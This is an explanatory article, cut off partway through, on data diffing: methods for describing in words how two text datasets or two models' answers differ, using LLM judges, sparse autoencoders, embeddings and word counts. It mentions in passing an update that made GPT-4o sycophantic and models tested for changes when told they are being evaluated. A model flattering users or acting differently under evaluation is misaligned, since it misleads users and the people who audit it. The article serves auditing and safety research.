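# Data diffing: describing in words how two text datasets or two models' outputs differ

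## What data diffing is

Data diffing describes in words how two collections of text differ. A data diff is a list of statements in ordinary language, each naming a property that is more common in one collection than in the other. The collections may be two parts of a training set, customer reviews from two different years, or the answers that two AI models give to the same questions. The word "diff" comes from programming, where a diff tool shows the lines that changed between two versions of a program.

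Google released a preview of a revised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small language model, while the stable version was still in use. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) sent both versions the same 1,000 prompts, taken from real conversations between people and chatbots, and looked for sentences that described how the two sets of answers differed. One good sentence was that the preview uses tables to present structured information. Anyone can check this by counting, since tables appear in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's. "The preview gives better answers" would be too vague to check this way. "The preview types the character | more often" is true, because that character separates the columns of a table, but readers would have to work out that the difference is in the use of tables. "The stable version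 writes more equations" would be clear and easy to check but false, since equations appear in 5.2% of its answers and 11.1% of the preview's.

Such a sentence is called a hypothesis, whether or not anyone has checked it. It is a claim about rates, so the hypothesis about tables is still a good one even though about 86% of the preview's answers contain no table.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) first set the task in this form in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*. People are slow at it because they may have to read hundreds of samples to find a pattern, so the paper used one language model to propose descriptions and another to check them. Its examples included how opinions on Twitter shifted from one year to the next, and how the inputs that activate a given unit of a neural network differ from those that do not, where the answer might be "is military-related".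 *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the system the user's goal along with the two collections, for instance to compare the side effects of two drugs from patients' own reports. The name "data diffing" was introduced with a different way of proposing hypotheses, which uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a language model's internal state into recognisable pieces. After a forum post in 2025, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) presented that method at the machine learning conference ICML in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which calls the task "dataset diffing" in its main text.

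### The task and the judge

Call the collections A and B, and let T(h, t) be a number between 0 and 1 for how certain it is that hypothesis h is true of a text t. In their 2023 paper Zhong and colleagues define the validity of h as its average over A minus its average over B:

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim A}[T(h,t)] - \mathbb{E}_{t \sim B}[T(h,t)]$$

If T takes only the values 0 and 1, V is the difference between two percentages. For the tables in the Gemini example, with the preview as A, V is 13.9 minus 0.7, or 13.2 percentage points. A value of 1 means that h is true of every text in A and of none in B. A negative value means that h is true of a larger share of B than of A, the reverse of the hypothesis. The task is to find sentences with a high V, without a list of candidates, since any sentence in the language could be one.

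A sentence can have a high V and still be useless. Suppose A holds essays that earned high marks, B holds essays that earned low ones, and a teacher wants to know how the writing styles differ. "Achieves higher scores" has a validity of 1 by construction but doesn't help the teacher. Zhong and colleagues therefore also ask for relevance to the user's goal, which is a matter of judgement. A high V also doesn't show why the datasets differ. If patients on drug A mention paranoia more often, the drug may be the cause, or doctors may prescribe it to a different sort of patient.

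Zhong and colleagues obtained T by paying three crowdworkers to judge each text and averaging their answers. This is expensive: even with one crowdworker per text, testing ten hypotheses on two sets of 1,000 answers takes 20,000 readings. Later work mostly uses an LLM judge, a large language model that receives a hypothesis and a text and outputs whether the text has the property. Jiang and colleagues have the judge assess one answer at a time, while Kempf and colleagues show it two answers to the same prompt and have it choose which has the property more strongly, with "neither" as an option.

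The verified difference is the gap between how often the judge finds the property in A and how often it finds it in B. Jiang and colleagues accept a hypothesis as valid when this gap exceeds one percentage point, which is a low bar. When they compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with other leading models of 2025, the largest accepted difference was in opening with an affirmation such as "Of course!", which Gemini did 50.9 points more often than any of the other models. The smallest was in sarcastic agreement, at 1.2 points, or twelve answers per 1,000 prompts.

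### Sparse autoencoders, latents and labels

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Then, layer by layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are the model's internal state, or activations. They encode the token and the context before it, and the model uses them to predict what comes next.

Dense embeddings are a more familiar way to turn text into numbers, and they take less compute. A dense embedding is a single list of numbers that represents a whole text, produced by a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together. Search engines rely on these embeddings. Their weakness for data diffing is that nobody can look at an individual number in the list, such as the 200th, and say what property of the text it stands for.

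A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces numbers that people can name. It takes the internal state for one token, a list x, and computes a second and much longer list a. From a it then tries to rebuild x:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first formula is the encoder and the second the decoder. The matrices W and the offsets b are what the SAE learns, σ is a simple function that typically sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each entry of a is a latent. Because a has more entries than x, copying x faithfully would be easy and would teach nobody anything, so training also presses the SAE to use as few latents as possible. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the standard objective, which training makes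 as small as it can:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the sizes of all the latents, and λ sets how much it counts relative to accuracy. Counting the active latents would measure sparsity more directly, but the count usually doesn't change when the latents change slightly, so it gives gradient descent, the usual training procedure, no direction to move in. Training could shrink every latent and lengthen the columns of the decoder matrix to compensate, which would lower the penalty without turning off any latents. To prevent this, designers usually fix the length of those columns at one. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each token.

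The motivating hypothesis is that an internal state is roughly a sum of many directions, each standing for some feature of the text, with only a few features present at any one token. If that is right, the shortest description of the state is a list of those few features, so a latent found this way should correspond to something a person can recognise. In practice, many latents do activate on text with one recognisable property, but the fit is imperfect. Barez and colleagues describe latents that duplicate one another, and general latents that stay inactive on some of the text they would otherwise cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

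Latents have no names after training, so Jiang and colleagues label each one by giving a language model ten random phrases on which the latent is active and ten on which it is not, and asking what the first group has that the second lacks. A latent that is active on text about dogs, for example, might be labeled "mentions of dogs". Labels can also describe properties of a text other than its subject. Latent 30037 in the SAE they used is labeled "model is stuck in repetitive output loop", and it was active on a French text that repeated the same few words over and over. Other labels need interpretation. When Jiang and colleagues compared ordinary answers with versions rewritten in an "organized" tone, a leading latent had a label about transitions between questions and answers in educational content. A person has to look at the texts to see how that label relates to the tone.

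The SAE that Jiang and colleagues used came from Goodfire and has 65,536 latents, of which 61,521 had labels. They suggest that the rest may be missing labels because Goodfire removed many harmful features before release. That would make the SAE less useful for finding harmful behaviour.

### Reading text that another model wrote

An SAE works only on the internal states of the model it was trained on. Goodfire's SAE was trained on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Jiang and colleagues used it to study answers from Grok-4 and GPT-5, whose internal states outsiders cannot see, by running the text of those answers through Llama. If an answer from Grok-4 ends with an offer of further help, Llama's internal state will reflect that offer, as it would if a person had written it. Llama is the reader model here, meaning that it supplies the latents but need not have written any of the text.

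Using the same reader for both collections also makes the comparison fair, because each latent has the same meaning on both sides. One can then count the texts in which each latent is active and see where the counts differ. However, the search covers only the properties for which the SAE learned a latent, which depends on its training data, in this case a large set of chatbot conversations. An active latent is also evidence only about the text, so it cannot show how Grok-4 came to write the sentence.

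### Two uses of "model diffing"

People often call a comparison of two models' outputs "model diffing", but the term also has an older meaning. Barez and colleagues define it as the search for differences in the features or circuits of two models, where a circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out some computation. In 2024, researchers used the term in Anthropic's online journal, the Transformer Circuits Thread, for tracking how an SAE's features change during fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) extends the approach to models with different architectures. It identified a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, and when the researchers suppressed that feature, the model would discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

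Kempf and colleagues, by contrast, use "model diffing" for comparisons that need only the models' answers. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind calls work on internal states white-box and work on outputs black-box. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add to the confusion because both white-box work and data diffing use them. White-box work applies an SAE, or a relative of it, to the internal states of the models being compared, while data diffing applies an SAE to the internal states of the model that reads the texts.

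Researchers with access to a model's internals can switch a feature off and see whether the behaviour changes, which gives causal evidence that comparing texts cannot. But a feature that seems to exist in only one model may be an artefact. Barez and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and current methods cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. Data diffing avoids this problem because it compares properties visible in the text, such as whether an answer contains a table. However, it misses any behaviour that the chosen prompts don't elicit.

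### Who wants such comparisons

The most obvious users are developers about to replace one version of a model with another. Their pre-release tests measure only what somebody thought to measure. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model sycophantic, and Anthropic suggests that a diff against the previous version, made with its white-box tool, might have flagged the change before release. Flattery is visible in a model's answers, so comparing the two versions' outputs might also have revealed it, if the prompts invited flattery. Outside testers could have made this comparison too, since they can usually send prompts to a commercial model but cannot inspect its internals. Kempf and colleagues recommend comparing outputs, as a supplement, to both developers and outside testers. They do not consider the methods well enough tested to serve as a safety audit on their own.

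People who choose training data can also compare two candidate datasets before training, or a model's answers before and after training on one of them. Google DeepMind lists the second comparison among its intended uses, because training on a narrow dataset can change a model's behaviour far outside that dataset's subject. Another use is diagnosing a model's errors. Of the 675 problems that Zhong and colleagues collected in 2023, 131 came from machine learning, and some of these compare the inputs a model gets right with those it gets wrong.

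Auditors of modified models want to know what side effects a modification had. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) looked for the side effects of training a model on another model's written reasoning, editing particular facts stored in a model, and making a model unlearn something. They generated 135 hypotheses for each modified model from one bank of prompts and tested them on held-out texts. An average of 108 passed for the model trained on reasoning and 41 for the model with edited facts, though the latter number varied considerably between runs. The result for edited facts is more surprising because editing a few facts is supposed to leave everything else unchanged.

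## Why an embedding distance says how much two datasets differ but not how

A developer who worries about the side effects of an edit could skip hypotheses and instead turn both models' answers into dense embeddings, average each set, and measure the distance between the averages. This needs no judge and takes little compute, but as Jiang and colleagues point out, the single number it gives measures how much the texts differ without describing how. The embeddings do retain some information about how the texts differ, and several methods try to recover it.

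### Cosine, mean discrepancy and classifier accuracy

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity of the mean embeddings. If μ_A and μ_B are the average embeddings of collections A and B, it is

$$\cos(\mu_A,\mu_B)=\frac{\mu_A\cdot\mu_B}{\lVert\mu_A\rVert\,\lVert\mu_B\rVert}$$

A value of 1 means that the averages point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. This is enough to rank fifty candidate datasets by closeness to one already in use, or to notice that users' questions have drifted since last month. But an average doesn't show the spread around it. If half the answers in A are formal and half are chatty, and all the answers in B are somewhere in between, the two averages can be the same.

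Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can catch that case. It converts each text t into a list of features φ(t), which may be much longer than an embedding, and takes the squared distance between the average features:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(A,B)=\left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}_{t\sim A}[\phi(t)]-\mathbb{E}_{t\sim B}[\phi(t)]\,\right\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}_{A,A}[k]+\mathbb{E}_{B,B}[k]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{A,B}[k]$$

Here k is the kernel, a score for how alike two texts are. The last three terms are the averages of k over pairs of texts from A, pairs from B, and pairs with one text from each. MMD is large when texts resemble their own collection more than the other one. With some kernels, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but with others it misses most differences. If the only feature is whether an answer is correct, MMD is the squared difference between two models' accuracies, so two equally accurate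 models have an MMD of zero even if one answers in verse and the other in prose.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) used MMD to check companies that host Meta's open Llama models and sell access to them. A host can save money by storing the model's weights at lower precision without telling customers. The kernel counted the positions where two answers have the same token. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test caught altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. It then flagged 11 of 31 real services, for less than a dollar each. Some were further from Meta's original than a different language model would have been. But the distance doesn't show whether the host compressed the model, watermarked its text or got a setting wrong.

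The same test could detect that fine-tuning a Llama model on computer code had changed how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. This is the kind of side effect the developer is worried about, and again the test shows only that the continuations changed, not how they changed.

A third measure is the accuracy of a classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, train a classifier f to guess which collection a text came from, then count its correct guesses on n held-out texts:

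$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\left[f(t_i)=\ell_i\right]$$

Here ℓ is the true collection, and the bracket equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the collections are equally large and come from the same source, accuracy should be near 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n), or 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 texts. Lopez-Paz and Oquab consider accuracy's interpretability an advantage over MMD, whose units are hard to interpret.

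Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, applied this measure to chatbots. They gave five models the same prompts and fine-tuned an embedding model to recognise which one had written each answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Accuracy was 99.3% when it only had to distinguish ChatGPT from Claude, but 63.1% for two closely related models, the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. It was under 60% when the same model wrote all the answers using two different sampling methods.

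The measure works well for detecting whether two sources differ at all. It is worse at ranking large differences, because every pair among the five chatbots scored between 97% and 100%. The score depends on the classifier too, since older embedding models reached only 90 to 92% on the same five-way task. A classifier could also reach 100% from a single quirk, if one model began every answer with "Certainly!" and otherwise wrote exactly like the other.

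### What the number leaves out

Suppose an embedding has only three numbers, with known meanings: the first represents everything the collections share, the second tone, and the third topic. Collection A has the mean (1, 0, 0). If collection B is on the same topic but more sarcastic, its mean could be (0.9, 0.436, 0). If B instead has the same tone but a different topic, its mean could be (0.9, 0, 0.436).

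All three means have length 1, to three decimals, so each candidate's cosine with A is its first number, 0.9. The squared distance from A is 0.1² + 0.436², or 0.2, for both. If the texts scatter equally in all directions around their means, the best possible classifier separates either candidate from A with the same accuracy. A developer who sees only the 0.9 cannot tell whether the difference is sarcasm or a change of subject.

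The difference vectors, B minus A, distinguish the two cases. They are (−0.1, 0.436, 0) and (−0.1, 0, 0.436), which are almost at right angles. The distinction disappears only when someone reduces each vector to its length, so anyone who has the embeddings can preserve it by keeping the full vectors.

The vector is hard to interpret because the numbers in a real embedding have no names. Rotating the toy space by 45 degrees in the plane of tone and topic moves the sarcastic mean to (0.9, 0.308, 0.308) and the off-topic mean to (0.9, −0.308, 0.308), but leaves every cosine and distance unchanged. If training rewards only the right similarities between texts, it doesn't favor the original space over the rotated one. But in the rotated space, the second and third numbers each mix tone with topic.

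People also disagree about which axes to compare texts on. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models. One had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido. Anyone who picks an embedding is deciding whether such stories count as similar, usually without realizing it.

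### Putting a name to the direction

It is therefore a little unfair to say that embeddings don't show how two collections differ. The difference vector contains at least part of the answer, and statisticians have an equivalent for MMD, the witness function. *Localizing Global Discrepancies* (2026) defines it as

$$w(t)=\mathbb{E}_{t'\sim A}[k(t,t')]-\mathbb{E}_{t'\sim B}[k(t,t')]$$

The witness function scores a text by how much more the text resembles A than B. MMD is the average of this score over A minus its average over B, as Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Witness Two-Sample Test*. According to *AutoML Two-Sample Test* (2022), classifier accuracy also amounts to a difference of averages, with the classifier's output as the score.

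The validity V of a hypothesis has the same form, except that the score comes from a sentence. If one uses the sentence as a classifier, guessing A whenever it is true of a text, and the collections are equally large, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}V$$

Someone who guessed "preview" whenever a Gemini answer contained a table would be right 56.6% of the time. Conversely, the 99.3% accuracy for ChatGPT against Claude corresponds to a V of 98.6 percentage points. It is hard to imagine a readable sentence that is true of nearly all of ChatGPT's answers and almost none of Claude's. A classifier can reach such a figure by combining many weak clues. A score with a name is readable, but it will usually separate the collections less well.

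The obvious way to name a direction is to read the texts that lie furthest along it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest inspecting the examples on which the classifier is most confident. In *What is different between these datasets?*, Babbar, Guo and Rudin (2024) argue that knowing a dataset has changed is not enough and, among other remedies, propose showing users typical examples that are rarer in one dataset than in the other. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) automates the reading by sorting texts along a direction and prompting a language model to describe what sort of text tends to come later in the list.

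In that procedure, a language model reads the texts and names the difference, while the embedding only determines their order. The procedure can also fail when several differences coincide. If B is both more sarcastic and more about sport, the texts at the far end of the order will be both sarcastic and about sport, and the language model may well output only "sport".

A probe avoids this by giving a property such as formality a direction of its own. It is a small classifier trained on labelled texts, in this case formal and informal ones. Projecting the difference vector onto the probe's direction shows how far apart the collections are in formality. This works well for properties that somebody thought to label, but it doesn't detect differences that nobody expected.

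An SAE is more like thousands of probes that nobody had to specify in advance, nearly all of them labeled. Some researchers have trained SAEs on dense embeddings, but Jiang and colleagues use the reader model's internal state at every token. The choice matters because no naming method can recover a property that the embedding barely represents.

### Dense embeddings lean towards topic

Jiang and colleagues tested what dense embeddings represent by using them to search for texts by their properties. One query asked for answers in which the model was stuck in a repetitive loop. The first result from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large was a passage that described a model's context memory becoming corrupted but didn't loop itself. The SAE's top results did loop, including a recipe that repeatedly listed the same diced tomato and onion.

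In a stronger version of the dense method, a language model first wrote examples of what to look for, such as "The sky is blue" repeated several times. The top result was then "Grass is green." This version scored 0.129 on the query and the SAE scored 0.532, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards ranking the right texts first.

The dense method beat the SAE on some queries. It scored 0.860 to the SAE's 0.443 at finding prompts that ask for a joke, and 0.719 to 0.110 at finding prompts that ask for a story. Matching by meaning probably works here because the query and the text use similar words. Across six collections of 10,000 texts each, the SAE was clearly ahead on three, clearly behind on one and about level on two. Combining the two rankings beat either method alone on five of the six, which suggests that the methods detect different things.

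The second test was clustering, in which an algorithm sorts texts into groups by similarity. Jiang and colleagues clustered 1,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Dense embeddings grouped the solutions by the subject of the problem: time and distance, money, or counting objects. An embedding model that accepts instructions was told to focus on the style of step-by-step reasoning, but it produced nearly the same three groups.

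When only the 500 SAE latents with labels closest to "step by step reasoning" were kept, one group now contained solutions that proceed with "First" and "Then", another contained solutions that justify each step with "so" or "since", and the third contained solutions that go straight to the calculations.

To check whether such groups were real, a language model was given only their descriptions and asked to assign each solution to one of them. It assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions in the SAE's groups correctly, compared with a third expected from guessing. For the dense groups, it got over 90% right on money and counting but only 42% on time. The SAE's groups are therefore different from the dense ones but not cleaner, and in the dense embedding space they looked only slightly more compact than random sets of solutions. The comparison also somewhat favors the SAE, because the instructable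 model dates from 2023 and a newer one might follow the instruction better.

Dense embeddings can still contain information about style. Sun and colleagues gave all their chatbots the same prompts, so topic alone could hardly have identified which chatbot wrote a response, yet a fine-tuned embedding model identified it almost every time. But the notion of similarity that comes with a general-purpose embedding tends to reflect topic more than style, and both a cosine and a difference of means rely on it.

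SAEs aren't trained to place similar texts close together, so the distance between two lists of latents can be arbitrary. If an SAE has learned many latents for sadness and few for surprise, clustering may separate kinds of sadness before it separates sadness from surprise. Jiang and colleagues tried to recover known labels for sentiment and emotion in tweets and found no choice of latents that worked. General-purpose dense embeddings also failed, though models fine-tuned for the task do it well. Without filtering, the SAE sorted film summaries into groups such as those that begin with "A" or "An".

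This is a good reason not to swap one distance for another, but it matters less for data diffing, which only counts active latents and needs no distance between texts. Dense embeddings remain useful for tasks that depend on similarity of meaning, such as grouping proposed differences that are really the same.

### Counting words instead

A much older method already produces vectors with a name on every axis. It counts words. Linguists call the words that are unusually frequent in one collection its keywords, and the strength of the effect keyness. If p_A is the share of all words in A that are the word in question, two common measures are

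$$\text{LogRatio}=\log_2\frac{p_A}{p_B},\qquad \text{log-odds ratio}=\log\frac{p_A/(1-p_A)}{p_B/(1-p_B)}$$

A word that is eight times as common in A as in B has a LogRatio of 3. For rare words the two measures are nearly the same, apart from the base of the logarithm.

LogRatio and significance tests can rank words in opposite orders. Suppose A and B each have a million words. "The" occurs 60,000 times in A and 58,000 times in B, and some rare word occurs four times in A and once in B. The rare word has a LogRatio of 2, although chance could easily produce such counts, while "the" has a LogRatio of only 0.05. A significance test ranks "the" higher, because a gap of 2,000 is very unlikely to be chance, even though "the" is hardly characteristic of A. In *Measuring Keyness*, Evert (2022) recommends, as a compromise, computing a confidence interval for the LogRatio, corrected for the number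 of words tested, and ranking words by the end of the interval nearest to zero. Evert also prefers counting the documents that contain a word to counting its occurrences, so that one repetitive document can't dominate the count.

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. Simply subtracting one party's word shares from the other's put "women" on the Democratic list and "babies" on the Republican one, which reflects how each party framed the issue. But "to" dominated the Democratic list and "the" the Republican one. Deleting common function words, the usual fix, would also have removed "her", which surely matters in a debate about abortion. Better statistics help with such problems, but they don't help a reader interpret a word like "meth", which an earlier study mentioned by Monroe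 and colleagues ranked as the most Republican word of all.

No statistic can restore the context that counting removes. Take two patients' reports:

- "The drug stopped the pain but not the nausea."
- "The drug stopped the nausea but not the pain."

They contain the same words the same number of times. If A consisted of reports like the first and B of reports like the second, every keyness measure would be zero for every word, even though the drugs would have opposite effects. Counting words also splits a single property across many of them. A habit of opening with an affirmation might appear as "certainly", "sure", "absolutely" and "of course". The difference for each might be too small to stand out, and someone would still have to notice what they have in common.

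How much this matters in practice depends on the texts. Chatbots differ a lot in word choice. When Sun and colleagues removed punctuation and formatting and shuffled the words of every answer, a classifier still identified which of five chatbots wrote it 88.9% of the time. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases reached 85.5%. People can read its weights to see that ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

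But a classifier trained on Chinese translations of the answers was right 91.8% of the time, even though the translations kept hardly any of the original words. So some of the difference between the models must be in the content of their answers and how it is organized. To describe these differences, Sun and colleagues asked a language model to compare pairs of answers. It described ChatGPT's answers as more vivid and detailed and Claude's as plainer and more concise, a difference that readers could at most infer from a list of frequent words.

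## Choosing and pairing the texts to compare

Sun and colleagues could attribute the differences they found to the chatbots because all five had answered the same prompts. Data diffing doesn't itself ensure that texts are matched this way, so it can pick up differences that come only from how the texts were gathered. Testing on held-out texts doesn't remove these differences, because the held-out texts come from the same two collections, so the texts have to be chosen to prevent them.

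### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The cleanest comparisons change only one thing. Jiang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 2,000 programming problems with and without a line telling the model that it was being evaluated, so any difference beyond chance comes from that line. In another test, they had GPT-4o rewrite 500 chatbot answers in 13 different tones and compared each set of rewrites with the originals, which keeps the content nearly constant. Their film test was less controlled because it compared descriptions of films in one genre with 500 random descriptions from outside it. If the musicals happened to be older films, for example, the diff would include differences related to age as well as genre.

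When comparing two models, the prompts, decoding settings and length limit should be the same for both. Decoding picks each next token from the probabilities the model computes. Pope and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, which leaves those probabilities unchanged, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. They also compressed both models in the same way.

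Limits on answer length can hide differences and are easy to overlook. Kempf and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens per answer, while Pope and colleagues allowed only 112 to save memory and money. A 112-token limit cuts off most long answers, so a habit such as closing with an offer of help would rarely appear in the data. Pope and colleagues also gave their reasoning-trained model up to 196 extra tokens for thinking, then deleted the thinking. One of the hypotheses that passed their tests mentions the marker that closes the thinking passage, so some of that text evidently remained in the answers. It may account for part of the model's apparent tendency toward step-by-step analysis.

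Even with equal limits, answers can differ greatly in length. Kempf and colleagues compared a version of Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice with the original. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68.1 tokens, and the original's averaged 495.8. A latent that activates at random on one token in a thousand would be active at least once in 6.6% of texts of the shorter length and 39% of texts of the longer one, a gap of 32 points due only to length.

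Trimming all the answers to 68 tokens would remove this artefact, but it would also hide the fine-tuned model's terseness, which is a real and rather important difference. It seems better to keep the full answers, report the difference in length, and check whether the other differences persist among answers of similar length. If the texts can't be matched by length, one can still measure how strongly length is related to the differences. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026), which looked for individual style in documents by legal analysts, considered text length the most plausible confound and found a correlation of at most 0.11 between length and the stylistic pattern.

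### How a change of topic passes for a change of style

Two parts of a dataset share no prompts, so their topics may differ. Suppose A holds scientific abstracts from an early year and B holds those from a later one. Medicine makes up 70% of A but only 30% of B, and the other abstracts are about AI. In both years, 60% of medical abstracts and 20% of AI abstracts contain a hedge such as "may" or "suggests". The overall share with a hedge therefore falls from 48% in A to 32% in B because the mix of topics changed.

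The share of abstracts with a hedge is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, in A and 32% in B. "Abstracts in A hedge more" has a validity of 16 percentage points and would pass a test on any number of held-out abstracts. The description is true of the collections, but a reader would conclude that scientists have become bolder, even though each field hedges as often as before.

The validity V splits exactly into two parts. Let a and b be the shares of topic s in A and B, and let p and q be the rates of the property within that topic in A and B:

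$$V=\sum_s \frac{a_s+b_s}{2}\,(p_s-q_s)\;+\;\sum_s (a_s-b_s)\,\frac{p_s+q_s}{2}$$

The first sum is the difference within topics, and the second is the effect of the topic mix. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 16 points. Sampling both collections with the same topic proportions makes the second sum zero.

Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, studied 638,937 scientific preprints. Because 63% were about AI, a pooled analysis would mostly have shown the trend in AI, so they analysed each field separately and then repeated the analysis within at most ten topics per field. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the trend in hedging bent downwards in AI, statistics and quantitative biology but upwards in medicine. They also compared each trend with its earlier course, because scientific prose was already changing and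 a simple before-and-after comparison would count the continuation of an old trend as a new change.

The source of a text can mislead in the same way as its topic. In a sample of the Pile, a large training dataset, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for questions and answers tended to occur with latents for software, because the texts were Stack Exchange discussions. If one half of a dataset contained more Stack Exchange pages than the other, a diff could report a question-and-answer style and an interest in software as two findings, even though both came from that one difference. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) compared artists' concerns about AI art with public discussion of it, and guarded against this problem by repeating the comparison within each type of source and each period.

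A stricter solution is to use only one topic. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) compared the styles of 14 language models on texts about health misinformation. Some of the texts came from an earlier study, so the paper also reran one of the older models with the original settings to check whether the new set-up alone changed the style. Differences found on a single topic may not carry over to others. How closely the texts are matched also matters. According to *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (2025), Wegmann and colleagues found in 2022 that a model learned to represent style more independently of content when its training controlled for the conversation a text came from.

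When two models answer the same prompts, matching their answers by topic would remove differences that are themselves findings. For example, one model might answer a question about an actor with a paragraph on politics.

### Which prompts to use

Researchers have used quite different sets of prompts:

| Prompt set | What it contains | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat, 1,000 prompts | Real conversations between users and a chatbot | Kempf and colleagues |
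| Chatbot Arena, 1,000 prompts | Requests from people comparing chatbots | Jiang and colleagues |
| APPS, 2,000 problems | Programming tasks | Jiang and colleagues |
| Persona, 135 categories of 1,000 statements | Opinions and traits that a model may accept or reject | Pope and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA, 817 questions | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Pope and colleagues |
| BOLD, 23,679 sentence openings | The first six to nine words of sentences from Wikipedia | Pope and colleagues |

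WildChat and Chatbot Arena cover many subjects thinly, so they suit general questions, such as what users would notice if one model replaced another. APPS covers programming in depth and can show how models plan and explain code, but its prompts rarely elicit medical advice or flattery.

The choice of prompts can decide whether a diff finds anything. Pope and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. None of 135 hypotheses passed their tests on the Persona prompts, but an average of 10 out of 50 did on BOLD. Those hypotheses described side effects of the training that Persona alone would have missed: the model left sentences unfinished or completed them with vague or wrong facts.

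It is also hard to guess which prompts will reveal a difference. In another experiment, Pope and colleagues told a model to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without that instruction. Prompts about wanting a large following brought out the persona in 95% of cases, though few of the personas involved fame. Prompts about conservative politics did so in only 41%.

### Comparing the models within contexts

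Pope and colleagues group similar prompts into contexts and compare the two models within each. Twenty answers drawn from across BOLD would cover twenty subjects, and a language model reading them could easily miss a pattern that appears with only one subject. To form the contexts, they turn each prompt into a dense embedding and run k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of compact groups. Dense embeddings suit this step because they tend to reflect topic. Clustering produced 50 contexts for BOLD and 15 for TruthfulQA. Persona needed no clustering because its 135 categories could serve as the contexts.

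For each context, a language model then reads about twenty answers from each of the two models and proposes one hypothesis. Because the context contains many related prompts, the hypothesis has to describe something that recurs across them. Both models answered the same prompts, so the mix of topics is the same on both sides.

Comparing the models within separate contexts also shows how local a difference is. Pope and colleagues test each hypothesis on held-out answers from its own context and on answers from the others. The score is the probability that a judge using the hypothesis ranks a random answer from one model above a random answer from the other, so 0.5 is chance. For the model with edited facts, one hypothesis from a context about entertainers scored 0.877 in that context and 0.555 in the others. Pooling the contexts would almost hide such a difference. If a habit appears in half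 of one model's answers in just one of 50 equal-sized contexts, it appears in only 1% of that model's answers overall.

### Reading the prompt along with the response

Jiang and colleagues passed only the responses through the reader model. Kempf and colleagues object that "Yes, you should do it" is kind advice in answer to "Should I help my friend?" but dangerous advice in answer to "Should I hurt my friend?", so they give the reader model both the prompt and the response. Including the prompt allows the latents on the word "Yes" to differ between the two cases, even though the response is identical.

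They then count latents on the tokens of the response only. For latent i, they take its largest activation over those tokens and treat the latent as active in the text if that value is above zero:

$$v_i=\max_{t\,\in\,\text{response}} a_i(t)$$

Including the prompt's tokens when comparing two models' answers would hide differences. Both models receive the same prompt, so a latent that the prompt activates would count as active for both, whatever they answered. Suppose 40% of the prompts contain mathematical notation, and one model uses it in 10 percentage points more of its answers than the other, both on those prompts and on the rest. The difference would disappear on the 40%, and the measured gap would fall from 10 points to 6.

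The judge needs the prompt for the same reason, and Kempf et al. and Pope et al. both provide it. Texts from a training corpus usually have no prompt to provide.

### How rare a behaviour can be

Suppose one model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a thousand and the other model never does. The probability of at least one such answer in 1,000 prompts is

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

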